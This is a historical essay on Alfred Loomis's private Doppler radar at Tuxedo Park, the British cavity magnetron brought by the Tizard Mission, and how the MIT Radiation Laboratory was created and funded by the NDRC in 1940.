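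Loomis's simple set could have measured distance if it had sent pulses, or if it had swept its frequency up and down and compared the frequency of the returning wave with the frequency going out at that moment, as some aircraft altimeters already did by 1940. It did neither, so it would have been little use to a night-fighter pilot, who must know how far ahead the bomber is to close in without overshooting or hitting it. Anti-aircraft gunners also need the distance to aim ahead of the target and to set the fuses on their shells.

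Low power was the other limitation. The strength of an echo follows from a standard formula:

echo power = P × G² × λ² × σ ÷ ((4π)³ × R⁴)

P is the transmitter's power, G is the factor by which the antenna concentrates the beam, λ is the wavelength, σ is the target's effective reflecting area and R is its distance. A one-watt transmitter working at ten centimetres might have a dish one metre across, for which G is about 600. An aircraft three kilometres away with a reflecting area of one square metre would return about 0.00000000000002 watts. These are round figures for a set of this general kind, because Alvarez's account does not give the size of Loomis's antenna.

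The leak from the transmitter makes such a faint echo harder to hear. If only a millionth of the transmitter's one watt leaks into the receiver, the leak is still almost fifty million times stronger than the echo. The shift in frequency separates the two, but only while the transmitter runs steadily. Any slight flutter in the klystron's output creates noise at the same low frequencies as the aircraft's tone, and that noise masks a weak echo.

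Better workmanship could improve the receiver, but because the formula contains the fourth power of R, the transmitter power needed rises much faster than the range. To detect a target ten times as far away with the same antenna and receiver, Loomis would have needed ten thousand times the power. His klystron produced about one watt, so he would have needed about ten kilowatts.

Loomis could have read about pulses, even though the Navy's work was secret. Chance, who worked at the Radiation Laboratory for more than five years, points out that Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve had published their pulse method in 1926, after using it to measure the height of the ionosphere, the layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves. But pulses make poor use of a weak tube. A one-watt klystron that transmits for a millionth of a second, a thousand times a second, sends out only a thousandth of a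 watt on average, while a continuous wave uses the tube's whole output. The Doppler method was probably a sensible choice given the tube Loomis could buy, although it left him with a set that could not measure distance.

William Hansen, who had designed a similar radar at Stanford, had the same trouble. According to Alvarez, Hansen spent the next few years looking for a wartime use for it, with little success. This suggests that the weakness was in the method and the tube, and that a more skilful team at Tuxedo Park would not have done much better. Invention & Technology notes that engineers returned to the Doppler shift years later to pick out moving objects.

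### One of two sets in the country

Alvarez says that Loomis's laboratory had built one of the two microwave radar sets in the United States by the time the Tizard Mission, a British delegation, arrived in the late summer of 1940. The other, Hansen's, came first. According to some histories, however, no American had built a microwave radar before 1941. Both claims are defensible because they depend on different definitions of "microwave" and "radar".

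| Meaning of "microwave radar" | Early American example | Date | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set that detects objects with waves of about 10 cm | RCA's equipment, in trials with the Signal Corps | 1934 | RCA and US Army |
| Pulsed set with waves shorter than a metre | Bell Laboratories' set | 1939 | AT&T |
| Doppler set with a klystron | Hansen's set, followed by Loomis's | 1939–40 | Sperry and Stanford for Hansen's, Loomis for his own |
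| Pulsed set with waves of about 10 cm | Radiation Laboratory's first system | End of 1940 or January 1941 | Federal contract |

The 1941 date depends on reserving "radar" for pulsed sets, which measure distance. Even by that definition, the choice between 1940 and 1941 is close. According to the NDRC's report, the Radiation Laboratory's first pulsed microwave system was ready for operation by the end of 1940, and the first experimental system operated successfully in January 1941. The 1941 date holds if a historian counts only pulsed sets at about ten centimetres and uses the January date.

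Alvarez's count of two, by contrast, leaves out the low-power microwave collision-warning device that, according to Invention & Technology, RCA's scientists took to radio engineers' conferences in 1934, before the company worked with the Signal Corps. Those experiments had ended by 1936, so he may still be right about the sets that existed in 1940. He also leaves out Bell's set, which worked at 43 to 60 centimetres. Many engineers of the time called any wave shorter than a metre a microwave, but Alvarez was thinking of the ten-centimetre band.

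Loomis's set is therefore best described as the second American radar to use a klystron. It followed a design Hansen had already tried and used a tube invented by others, and the Army and RCA had detected objects at a similar wavelength six years before. Alvarez, one of the Radiation Laboratory's first members, recalled that none of them had seen a working radar until Loomis showed them his. They had no access to the services' secret sets, so Loomis's demonstration was useful to them even if his machine had no military future.

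Neither Alvarez nor Conant, in her interviews, says how much Loomis's set cost. The Navy's XAF, which had far more power and a much larger antenna, had cost just over $25,000 to build. Loomis's set was a truck full of equipment built around a one-watt tube, and apart from wages it may have cost no more than the XAF. This was a small expense for a man who had made tens of millions during the Depression.

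### A cyclotron for Lawrence

Loomis's nuclear interests involved much larger sums, but most of the money came from other people. In 1936 Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron, came to a conference at Tower House. A cyclotron holds charged particles on a curved path between the poles of a magnet and pushes them twice in every turn, so that they spiral outwards as they gain speed. Conant said on C-SPAN that Lawrence and Loomis became best friends over the weekend, and that Loomis wanted to back Lawrence's research. She said Lawrence was spending more than half his time travelling the country to ask companies and foundations for money and parts.

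By 1939 Lawrence wanted a cyclotron with magnet poles 184 inches (4.7 metres) across. The largest he had built was 60 inches. For a given magnet strength, the energy a particle can reach rises with the square of the diameter until the particle approaches the speed of light, so tripling the diameter promised about nine times the energy. Lawrence wanted this energy to study the atomic nucleus. The machine had no military purpose when Loomis began supporting it, so unlike the radar set, it is not an example of private military research. Its magnet was later used in wartime work on separating uranium.

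Loomis went to Berkeley in 1939 to help raise the money. Alvarez, then a young member of Lawrence's laboratory, says Loomis sought out the junior staff and asked each of them what they were doing and planned to do next. Loomis also learned all he could about cyclotron engineering.

Loomis was most useful in gathering scientists' support for the cyclotron. The project was asking for more money than any donor had ever given to physics, and a foundation might have expected rival physicists to object. Loomis helped to secure the almost unanimous support of the country's leading scientists, which according to Alvarez spared the Rockefeller Foundation from having to judge between factions. A well-known photograph from March 1940 shows Lawrence and Loomis at Berkeley with Bush, James Conant of Harvard, and the brothers Arthur and Karl Compton, discussing how to finance the cyclotron. Within three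 months, four of the six were running or advising the new NDRC, so the campaign for the cyclotron had already brought together many of the people who would organise wartime research.

The Rockefeller Foundation approved its grant of $1.15 million in April 1940. Alvarez, writing decades later, gives the amount as $2.5 million, more than twice the actual figure. The grant, for a single scientific instrument, was nearly double the $653,350 that Congress gave directly to the Naval Research Laboratory for the whole 1941 budget year.

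Once the grant was secured, Loomis looked for ways to make it go further. Alvarez had remarked to him that the war in Europe had pushed the price of copper to almost twice that of aluminium for the same volume. Aluminium has about 60 per cent more electrical resistance, so an aluminium coil needs 1.6 times as much metal to match the resistance of a copper one, but at little more than half the price, the metal would cost nearly a fifth less. Alvarez thought no more about it, but a few days later Loomis showed him long calculations for several altered designs of the cyclotron. They proved Alvarez wrong, because an aluminium coil has to be larger, which affects the rest of the magnet. Loomis had spent a day or two on the chance of saving $50,000, while Alvarez and his colleagues were used to ignoring any improvement smaller than a factor of ten.

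Loomis then used his business contacts to buy the metal. He took Lawrence to see the Guggenheims, whose family fortune came from mining, and they agreed on a favourable price for copper. For the iron, he telephoned Edward Stettinius, the chairman of U.S. Steel, and asked when he could bring someone to meet him. Lawrence gave Stettinius his speech about the great cyclotron, and soon he and Loomis were back in Loomis's apartment, celebrating with a drink. Alvarez, who heard this story from Lawrence, does not say how much the bargains saved.

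### Fermi's chain reaction and the government's $6,000

Early in 1940, Loomis was back in Berkeley. He told Alvarez that his next big project was to arrange funding for Enrico Fermi's plans to build a nuclear chain reactor.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. If at least one of these, on average, splits another nucleus, the reaction continues. The reaction grows if the average is even slightly above one. At 1.01, the number of neutrons almost triples in a hundred generations. Most of the new neutrons move too fast to split ordinary uranium efficiently, and others escape or get absorbed. Fermi, at Columbia, hoped to slow the neutrons down by embedding the uranium in graphite, a form of carbon. First he needed several tons of very pure graphite to find out how many neutrons the carbon would absorb.

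The government was already supporting uranium research on a tiny scale. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a uranium bomb, Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The Army and Navy agreed to provide $6,000 from their existing funds for graphite and other supplies, and the money reached Columbia in February 1940. This was about 0.5 per cent of the Rockefeller grant for the cyclotron, and less than a quarter of what the Navy had spent on the XAF. As with pulsed radar, the services found the money without asking Congress to approve the project by name.

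Loomis had found another promising subject on which the government was spending very little. Alvarez's account suggests that Loomis intended to raise the money from others, as he had for the cyclotron, but it includes no sum or donor's name. The plan went no further because the Tizard Mission drew him fully into radar a few months later. The NDRC took over the uranium committee in June 1940 and gave Columbia a $40,000 contract that November.

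Loomis may also have influenced uranium research by passing on information. Conant told C-SPAN that the chemist George Kistiakowsky, who had worked at Tuxedo Park as a young man, heard from European scientists about German research on uranium and reported it to Loomis. By her account, Loomis told Bush, who told Roosevelt. She thinks these contacts partly explain why American uranium research moved as quickly as it did. The government's spending does not support this claim for 1940, when the work was moving slowly, and she gives no date for the warning. *American Scientist*'s review of her book (2002) calls Loomis a minor figure in the development of the atomic bomb. By the time he heard about Fermi's plans, Einstein's letter had reached the president, and the first money for Fermi's graphite came from the Army and Navy.

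## How did the private project become a government laboratory at MIT?

Karl Compton made Loomis chairman of the Microwave Committee in the summer of 1940, and by 11 November a new, federally backed laboratory was operating at MIT. Its founders based its work on the cavity magnetron, a British tube, rather than on anything Loomis's staff had made. They brought in people from Tuxedo Park and used several of Loomis's ideas, but scrapped his radar set.

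### A committee before the British came

Compton headed Division D of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which dealt with detection and instruments. The first plans, in June 1940, were for a section to study searchlights, sound and infrared as well as microwaves, but Compton's group narrowed this to microwaves almost at once. According to the NDRC's report on radar, the choice left longer-wave radar to the Army and Navy engineers who had developed it and were busy getting it into production. The civilians could take on work that the services thought too speculative for their own laboratories. The choice was a gamble, because nobody at the NDRC yet knew that the British had a powerful microwave tube.

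The official histories show that the committee existed before the British arrived. The NDRC's report dates it to June, and the Navy's aviation chronology, in HistoryCentral's *United States Naval Aviation 1910-1995*, puts its first meeting on 14 July. The same chronology dates the first radar talks with the British to 29 August, more than six weeks later. Chance, however, writes that the committee was formed within a week of the British visit, and Alvarez describes it as newly formed when the British stayed at Tuxedo Park.

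Four men attended the July meeting: Loomis, Edward Bowles of MIT, Ralph Bown of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Hugh Willis of Sperry Gyroscope. James Phinney Baxter wrote the official history of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the larger agency that absorbed the NDRC in June 1941. His *Scientists Against Time* (1946) lists four more original members: Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, R. R. Beal of RCA, George Metcalf of General Electric and J. A. Hutcheson of Westinghouse. Five of the eight therefore worked for companies that could expect to sell radar equipment. Alvarez, however, says that Loomis brought Lawrence in during the British visit, which may be correct, since the NDRC's report describes Loomis calling in members over time.

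Before the government gave them a joint task, the committee's chairman (Loomis), its secretary (Bowles) and one of its member companies (Sperry) already had private arrangements with one another in the small field of microwave research. According to the NDRC's report, Loomis gave money in 1939 for research at MIT on how microwaves travel, and in the spring of 1940 he arranged with Bowles for MIT's engineers to work at Tuxedo Park. Sperry was also paying Bowles's group to develop a klystron aircraft detector. The group built a crude one on the base of a Sperry searchlight, with one metal horn to transmit and two to receive.

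During the summer, committee members inspected the Army's and Navy's radar. The services' sets had good range, but their beams were at least 10 degrees wide, and the search sets gave a target's direction only to within 3 or 4 degrees. At a distance of 15 kilometres, an error of 3 degrees is about 800 metres. Neither service had seriously begun to develop radar for aircraft. According to the NDRC's report, probably fewer than two dozen Americans were working full time on pulsed radar when war broke out in Europe, while the British Air Ministry's laboratory had 200 to 300 people.

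The committee concluded that microwaves would be very valuable if someone could generate them at high enough power. The Army's engineers had reached much the same conclusion by 1936.

### Secrets in a deed box

Henry Tizard, the rector of Imperial College in London, had chaired the committee that promoted British radar from 1935. Early in 1940 he suggested that Britain give its military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production. Winston Churchill gave final approval on 9 August, with France defeated and Britain under air attack. According to Alvarez, the British were ready to share their best tube because everyone in Britain who could have developed microwave radar was already working on more immediate problems.

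Redhead (2001) follows the Tizard Mission almost day by day in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*. Tizard flew out on 14 August. Most of his colleagues sailed from Liverpool two weeks later with a black metal deed box containing blueprints, manuals, films and one magnetron. The mission's radar specialists were John Cockcroft, a Cambridge physicist, and Edward Bowen, who had worked on Britain's airborne radar. They reached Washington on 11 September. The next day, the Army gave the NDRC permission to discuss secrets with them, and the Navy followed four days later.

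On 19 September Cockcroft and Edward Bowen went to Loomis's apartment in Washington with a Canadian radar scientist, John Henderson. Compton and Admiral Harold Bowen of the Naval Research Laboratory were also there. The visitors had by then examined the American work at ten centimetres and found nothing like their own tube, the magnetron. They brought it out and said it could produce 10-kilowatt pulses at that wavelength. Edward Bowen later recalled that the Americans were shaken.

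Baxter puts the first showing nine days later, at Tuxedo Park. Redhead's date is better because it rests on the memory of a man who was in the room, and who also remembered bringing out the magnetron "once again" at Tuxedo Park. But Baxter was writing about members of the Microwave Committee, and Loomis was the only member at the apartment, so Baxter's date may well be right for the others.

Cockcroft and Bowen spent the weekend of 28 and 29 September at Loomis's house in Tuxedo Park. Bowles, Willis and Charles Lauritsen, a physicist from the California Institute of Technology, also came. This time the British showed them the drawings and construction details too. The group agreed that if the tube worked as promised, the committee would immediately contract with Bell Laboratories for copies. They also decided that radar for night fighters was the most urgent need.

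Loomis told his cousin Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, about the British disclosures. Stimson wrote in his diary that, according to Loomis, the Americans could now start two years ahead of where they had been, and were getting far more from the British than they could give in return. Loomis was excited and made the estimate quickly, but he knew better than almost anyone what his own laboratory had achieved.

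### How the cavity magnetron works

A cavity magnetron is a block of copper with a round hole through the middle and several smaller cavities around it, each opening into the central hole through a slot. A heated rod in the centre, the cathode, gives off electrons, which a high voltage pulls outwards. A strong magnet bends their paths, so they swirl around the cathode and past the slots. Each cavity has a natural frequency, like a bottle when someone blows across its neck, and electrical oscillations build up inside it. The oscillating fields at the slots speed up some electrons, which curve back to the cathode, and slow down others, which drift outwards and give up energy to the cavities. The electrons form a pattern like the spokes of a wheel, turning in step with the oscillations, and a small loop of wire in one cavity carries the power away as microwaves.

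John Randall and Henry Boot worked out their design in one afternoon's discussion at the University of Birmingham in November 1939. The Admiralty was paying the university to develop tubes for ten-centimetre waves. The two men had started on detectors but had no microwave source to test them with, so they decided to make one. On 21 February 1940 their first model produced about 400 watts continuously at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres.

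That model needed a constantly running vacuum pump, and sealing wax held its joints together. Engineers at the British General Electric Company, a separate firm from the American one, turned it into a sealed tube that a factory could make. A French engineer brought them a magnetron with a large oxide-coated cathode, which could supply the heavy currents needed for pulses. They adopted this type of cathode, and by August their twelfth tube, the one that went to America, was producing about 10 kilowatts in pulses. The British government had paid for both the original research and the company's work, so neither Loomis nor any American investor contributed to the invention that made ten-centimetre radar practical.

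Others had put cavities in a magnetron before Randall and Boot. Redhead notes that A. L. Samuel of Bell Laboratories filed a patent on a four-cavity version in 1934. Soviet engineers got about 300 watts from theirs in 1936–37, and a Japanese company reached 500 watts by 1939. Randall and Boot almost certainly did not know of this work. In their design, the copper block formed part of the tube's outer wall, which made it easier to cool and let the magnet's poles sit closer together.

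Samuel was one of five tube specialists who met Cockcroft and Bowen at Bell Laboratories in New York on 3 October. On Sunday 6 October, Bowen took the magnetron to Bell's laboratory at Whippany, New Jersey, where the engineers switched it on. It had not run for two months. A glowing discharge about an inch long appeared at the output. According to Redhead, the people there estimated the power at about 15 kilowatts. Bell engineer F. B. Llewellyn remembered 10 kilowatts, and *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) gives the same figure. Bell's first copies produced 10 to 15 kilowatts, so either could be right.

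The next day Mervin Kelly, the director of Bell Laboratories, called Bowen in some agitation. His staff had X-rayed the tube and found eight cavities, but the British drawings showed six. Bowen had no explanation and suggested asking the engineers in England. Their leader, Eric Megaw, was puzzled too until he remembered that the first ten tubes had six cavities, the eleventh had seven and did not work, and the twelfth had eight. In the rush to hand over the tube, he had forgotten to have the drawings revised. The NDRC then gave Bell a contract for thirty copies of the tube.

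### What the extra power was worth

Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a radar's range grows only with the fourth root of its power:

range gain = (power gain)^(1/4)

According to *American Scientist*'s review of Conant's book, the British promised a thousandfold increase over any microwave transmitter known to the Americans. Radar range grows with the fourth root of transmitter power, so with everything else equal, a set that could follow an aircraft out to 2 kilometres could then follow it out to about 11.

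The true increase depends on which American tube one chooses for comparison. The table takes the lower figure of 10 kilowatts for the magnetron.

| American tube | Its power | Magnetron's advantage in power | Simple gain in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klystron, about 10 cm, continuous | 1 W | 10,000 times | 10 times |
| RCA's magnetron of 1939, 8 cm, continuous | 20 W | 500 times | 4.7 times |
| Bell's radar tubes, about 40 cm, pulsed | 2 kW | 5 times | 1.5 times |

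The magnetron's gains over the klystron and RCA's tube were smaller than they look, because the comparison is between its power during a pulse and the power of a tube that runs continuously. If the magnetron sends a thousand pulses a second, each a millionth of a second long, its average power is 10 watts, only ten times the klystron's.

A receiver for such short pulses also has to accept a band of frequencies about a million hertz wide, while a Doppler receiver detecting a steady tone might need only a thousand. The wider band lets in about a thousand times as much noise, so although the echo is 10,000 times stronger during the pulse, its ratio to the noise is only ten times higher. Range increases with the fourth root of that ratio, so by this estimate the magnetron would have extended the range of a set like Loomis's by a factor of only about 1.8.

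In practice it probably did much better than that. A pulsed transmitter is off when the echo returns, so its leakage can't mask a faint target.

Bell's tubes are the fairest comparison because they were also pulsed. The magnetron had five times their power, which alone would increase the range by only about half. But its waves were also about a quarter as long, which would make the echo about sixteen times stronger with a dish of the same size. Together, the extra power and shorter waves would make the echo about eighty times stronger, enough to triple the range with equally good receivers. Receivers for ten-centimetre waves were not yet that good, and improving them was one of the new laboratory's first jobs.

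### Bolling Field, Bell Laboratories or MIT?

A radar set needed other parts besides the magnetron: a circuit to feed it short bursts at thousands of volts, a sensitive receiver, a switch to protect the receiver from the outgoing pulse, an antenna and a display, all light enough for an aircraft. The companies on the Microwave Committee could make these parts, but somebody had to get them working together. The British urged the NDRC to set up one large laboratory to do this, with scientists from universities and industry, like the laboratories Britain had already created.

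The British also wanted the NDRC to start with radar for night fighters. On their existing 1.5-metre airborne radar, echoes from the ground hid everything farther away than the fighter's height, so a crew flying at 3,000 metres could detect nothing beyond 3 kilometres. If they flew lower to look for a low bomber, their range was even shorter. A narrow microwave beam could point ahead without touching the ground. The British calculated that a set with the new tube should detect a bomber at 3 or 4 miles (5 to 6 kilometres), and the Army's air force joined them in asking the NDRC to build one.

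Baxter explains that the order creating the NDRC gave it no power to build and run its own laboratories, as the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics could. But it could pay another institution to run one. The NDRC considered having Vannevar Bush's Carnegie Institution set up the laboratory at Bolling Field, a military airfield in Washington, or at the institution's own Department of Terrestrial Magnetism. It also considered renting space at Bell Laboratories, which was already testing the magnetron.

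The committee members decided that academic scientists would be easier to gather at an academic institution. This counted against Bell and, to a lesser degree, against Bolling Field, where the Carnegie Institution would have had to start from nothing. MIT was also close to the sea, which the British thought important, and could probably get facilities at Boston's airport. It had nearly twenty people with recent experience of microwaves, some of whom had just spent the summer at Tuxedo Park. Loomis's money had therefore strengthened MIT's claim a little, although Bowles's group had also had years of support from Colonel Green and then from Sperry.

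Compton was in an awkward position as both president of MIT and head of the NDRC division that would oversee the laboratory. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the Radiation Laboratory, he worried about the effect on the campus, and the committee had to persuade him. He agreed on 17 October but stayed out of the formal decision. The next day the Microwave Committee voted unanimously to recommend MIT. It adopted three projects: the night-fighter radar, a precise radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system that Loomis had proposed.

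The NDRC approved the contract on 25 October, with an initial $455,000 of federal money. MIT would employ the staff and provide the rooms, and Loomis's committee would supervise the work. Lee DuBridge, the laboratory's director, called it a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*. The term fits because the government paid for the laboratory and set its tasks but did not run it from day to day.

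### Lawrence finds the physicists

Loomis and Lawrence divided the next job, and Loomis dealt with the companies. The committee ordered several copies of each main part of the night-fighter set so that the staff would have equipment to work with when they arrived. The National Academies name AT&T, RCA, Sperry, Westinghouse and General Electric as the suppliers.

Lawrence recruited the staff, mostly young nuclear physicists, as the British had suggested. According to Alvarez, the British had found that nuclear physicists adapted to the unfamiliar rules of microwaves more quickly than professional radio engineers did. Many had also built cyclotrons, which need powerful radio-frequency equipment. Lawrence's former students had set up cyclotrons at universities across the country, and he travelled around asking them and their colleagues to join. He also took Alvarez, Edwin McMillan and Winfield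 Salisbury from his own laboratory. He turned down the directorship but persuaded DuBridge, a nuclear physicist at the University of Rochester, to accept it.

About 600 scientists came to MIT at the end of October for a conference on applied nuclear physics, which gave the recruiters cover. According to Lincoln Laboratory's account, people noticed that much of that year's programme concerned microwaves and that many private meetings were taking place. On 30 October Loomis and Compton gave a lunch at a Boston club for about two dozen recruits, who had to sign secrecy agreements before they heard what the work was.

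The new laboratory was called the Radiation Laboratory, after Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley. The name worked as a disguise because many of the staff were nuclear physicists, so outsiders would assume they were doing nuclear physics, which in 1940 seemed too undeveloped to affect the war.

Baxter dates the start of research to 10 November. The staff first met as a group the next day in a secure room at MIT, where they split into groups for the transmitter tubes, the pulse circuits, the antennas, the receivers, the other parts, and the assembly of the whole system. The NDRC's report puts the initial staff at about twenty-five, while AIP's *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991* gives thirty physicists. Bowen stayed on to advise them. Few of them knew much about radar, and he taught them the technical problems and what a night-fighter crew would need. Some expected to finish the basic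 research within nine to twelve months and then go home.

### What left Tuxedo Park

The clearest link between the two laboratories is the people who worked at both. According to the NDRC's report, several of the MIT engineers who had spent the summer at Tuxedo Park transferred to the Radiation Laboratory. They were returning to their own university, so the move was a smaller change for them than for Lawrence's recruits. Alvarez, who heard many of his stories about the Loomis Laboratory from its former staff, says that they also left to join. He does not say how many, but they can only have been a minority at MIT, where most of the founding scientists were university physicists.

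Very little equipment seems to have been worth moving. Loomis had already stopped work on his klystron radar when he demonstrated it to the founders of the Radiation Laboratory in the winter of 1940, and afterwards it was scrap. Alvarez says that once Loomis had seen the magnetron, he recognised how much better a pulsed radar would be and put all his effort into pulsed radar for the next five years. The companies supplied the parts for the new radar under federal contracts.

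Klystrons had failed as transmitters for Loomis's staff, but they were still useful in receivers. A microwave receiver mixes the faint echo with a steady signal of nearly the same frequency, which brings the echo down to a frequency that ordinary circuits can amplify. The steady signal needs very little power, so a small klystron could supply it. The British had developed one for this purpose by July 1940, and the Radiation Laboratory had a group working on klystrons from the start. Loomis's staff had useful experience with these tubes.

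Two of Loomis's ideas also shaped the laboratory's first programme. His navigation scheme, later called LORAN, used pulses from pairs of shore stations. A navigator would measure the interval between the arrival of the two pulses to find a line on the chart, and a second pair of stations would give another line, crossing the first at the navigator's position. For the gun-aiming radar he suggested conical scanning, in which the beam circles rapidly around the direction the antenna is facing. The echo stays steady if the target is straight ahead but grows and fades with each turn if it is off to one side, and the set uses this variation to determine which way to move.

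Loomis remained chairman of the committee that oversaw the laboratory, but did not become its director or join its permanent staff. According to *American Scientist*'s review, he visited only occasionally.

The Loomis Laboratory closed that November. Alvarez writes that Loomis shut it so that the people working there could join the Radiation Laboratory. Chance says that it closed "for reasons unclear to the surviving principals", but he doesn't name them, and he was wrong about when the Microwave Committee began, so his doubt is not strong evidence against Alvarez. Alvarez's reason explains why the radar work at Tuxedo Park stopped, and why it stopped in November, but not why Loomis didn't keep the mansion going for other research or reopen it after the war. Chance writes that the closure ended Loomis's life as an investigator. Loomis was then 53, busy with a federal committee, and responsible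 for a project that needed an airport, access to the sea, and far more physicists than Tower House could hold.

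## Who paid for the Radiation Laboratory, and what had Congress decided?

The federal government paid for the Radiation Laboratory from its first contract, which the NDRC approved before the staff arrived. The money almost certainly came from a general fund that Congress had voted in June 1940 for defence emergencies, and President Roosevelt decided how to use it. Congress had not voted on the laboratory or the NDRC. Private backers promised to fund the laboratory for a short time in the summer of 1941, but the two on record are MIT and John D. Rockefeller Jr., not Loomis.

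### Fifteen minutes with Roosevelt

Vannevar Bush first planned to go through Congress. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which he chaired, was a good model. Congress had created it in 1915 and paid for its laboratories, wind tunnels and research staff. No similar committee existed for weapons. The National Academy of Sciences, a self-governing society of eminent scientists, had to advise any government department that asked, but it had to wait to be asked, and its National Research Council had no money of its own for war research.

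According to Baxter, in May 1940 Bush had John Victory, the aeronautics committee's secretary, draft an Act of Congress to create a National Defense Research Committee. The president would appoint up to twelve unpaid members, including two each from the War Department, the Navy Department and the National Academy. The committee would "co-ordinate, supervise, and conduct" research on weapons, and could contract with universities, companies and individuals.

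Then the German army advanced across France, and Bush took his plan to the president instead. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, arranged a meeting for 12 June. Bush brought a one-page description of the committee, and Roosevelt approved it in less than fifteen minutes, writing "OK—FDR" on the page. Three days later, Roosevelt signed the letters appointing the members, with Bush as chairman.

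The committee still needed a legal basis, so Roosevelt used the Council of National Defense, a group of six cabinet secretaries that Congress had created in 1916 and that had been dormant for most of the time since the First World War. The 1916 law allowed the council to form committees of unpaid experts for special investigations. On 27 June Roosevelt approved the council's order establishing the NDRC, and the members held their first regular meeting on 2 July, less than three weeks after Bush had shown Roosevelt the page.

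Bush's draft would have let the NDRC conduct research itself. The council's order was the quicker route, but it only allowed the committee to pay others to do research. The Radiation Laboratory therefore had to belong to MIT.

Bush later described the creation of the NDRC as "an end run, a grab", meaning that a few scientists and engineers had obtained money and authority for new weapons without going through the usual channels. They already knew one another well. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II* presents Bush and Frank Jewett, the president of both the Academy and Bell Telephone Laboratories, as old colleagues who had served on the same scientific committees for years.

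The phrase makes the affair sound more hostile than it was. General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, the heads of the Army and Navy, were both cordial when Bush visited them. He had bypassed Congress in the sense that its members never debated his committee, but he still needed money from Congress.

### The Army's appropriation act of 13 June

Roosevelt got that money on 13 June, the day after he met Bush, when the *Military Appropriation Act, 1941* (1940) became law. In it, Congress gave him an "Emergency Fund for the President" of $66 million in cash and let him sign contracts for up to another $66 million, which Congress would have to pay for later.

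He could spend the fund on emergencies affecting national security and defence, and on "each and every purpose connected therewith". Congress gave examples, such as putting government-owned equipment in private factories, training civilian workers and buying scarce materials. It also included everything for which the War Department already had appropriations. Congress didn't name scientific research, but the Army had been paying for radar research out of those appropriations for years.

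Congress attached few conditions. It exempted the fund from the law that normally required officials to advertise for bids, so an agency could choose a contractor directly. The money was available immediately and remained so until 30 June 1942, by which date the president had to account to Congress for what he had spent or authorised.

Baxter writes that the committee was to draw on a substantial sum that Congress "was about to place at the President's disposal". He does not name this act as the source, but his description fits a fund that became law one day after the meeting. Although the fund was in an Army bill, Roosevelt also used it for civilian agencies. The *Department of State Appropriation Act, 1942* (1941) provided $150,000 to continue defence work, apparently the control of exports, that the State Department had done with allotments from this fund. Congress later voted $209,000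 to the Federal Communications Commission on the same basis. The fund is by far the most likely source of the NDRC's money, but without the allotment letters this remains an inference.

At a breakfast meeting in June 1940, Bush suggested that the NDRC might spend $5 million in its first year, which some of those present thought very high. By 8 July he was asking the Bureau of the Budget, which managed the president's spending plans, for $10 million. He got $6.5 million, about a tenth of the cash in the June fund. This was just enough to cover the roughly $6 million the committee spent in the year to June 1941.

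The military was not short of research money by then either. Marshall told Bush that the Army would probably have more research money in the coming year than it could use, because its laboratories would be busy getting existing equipment into production. He offered to transfer some to the NDRC. NIST's *World War II Research*, a chapter in the history of the federal standards bureau, states that in the decade before the war, Congress had appropriated every dollar the military requested for research and development.

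NIST's statement covers only the requests that reached Congress, and many ideas never did. In 1936, for example, the War Department refused to add money for aircraft detection, so Congress never had the chance to reject it. Still, the statement supports the view that the services' caution, rather than Congress, held back ten-centimetre radar.

Bush had another reason for wanting money that the services didn't control. In testimony that Baxter quotes, he told a House committee in 1945 that a military unit that both buys and develops weapons "tends to think all its geese are swans." Such a unit overrates its own inventions and is slow to adopt other people's. If the NDRC had depended on money from the Army and Navy, officers could have stopped any project they disliked. With an allotment from the president, it could start work on a night-fighter radar without first persuading the people responsible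 for the old one.

### The $455,000 contract

According to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, the contract that the NDRC approved on 25 October 1940 was worth $455,000, or 7 per cent of the committee's $6.5 million. This was a large sum for radar research, about eighteen times what the Navy had spent to build its XAF, but well under half of the Rockefeller Foundation's grant for Lawrence's cyclotron.

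The best guide to the contract's financial terms is Bush's December 1941 description of the agency's agreements in general. He called them "cost-basis contracts", meaning that the government paid what the work cost rather than a fixed price. A fixed price would have made little sense at MIT, because nobody knew in October 1940 what it would cost to get a magnetron, a receiver and an antenna working together in an aircraft.

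Baxter explains that a university typically supplied space, management and some of the scientists. At MIT most of the scientists came from elsewhere. They worked full time on the government's project and had no connection with MIT except that it paid them. The committee had already set the laboratory's tasks, so the funding did not leave professors free to follow their own interests.

A contract of this kind can still leave a university short of cash if it pays salaries and suppliers before the government reimburses it. By 1944 Congress had allowed the Army and Navy to pay the National Academy of Sciences in advance for research it managed on their behalf. According to the Academy's *The Postwar Organization of Science*, without advances it would have needed millions of dollars of its own to run a programme on the scale of the OSRD's. It is unclear whether MIT received advances under its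 first contract. If it did not, it was paying part of the laboratory's expenses from its own funds from the start, even though the government would eventually reimburse it.

The NDRC's chemists had already relied on this kind of trust. On 29 August 1940 the committee approved contracts with nineteen institutions for chemical research. The institutions agreed to begin at once, before anyone had drawn up the documents, and work was under way across the country when the September term opened. For a few weeks, at least some of them must have been spending their own money, relying on a federal promise.

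### Did Loomis pay until the federal money came?

The NDRC approved the contract more than two weeks before the laboratory opened, so the government had agreed to pay for the laboratory before it started running. The popular account, in which Loomis financed it until the government took over, is therefore unlikely unless the government's payment was late.

The claim that Loomis paid for the laboratory has two main sources. Conant told PBS NewsHour that he had started it "with his own money". Philanthropy Roundtable's *Loomis Laboratory* credits him with "timely personal donations" that kept military bureaucracy from slowing the scientists down, but gives no amounts or dates. Its chronology is also unreliable. It says Loomis had a working prototype by early 1941, but by then his laboratory had closed and his set had been scrapped. It also says he was put in charge of radar when the United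 States entered the war, when he had already chaired the Microwave Committee for nearly a year and a half.

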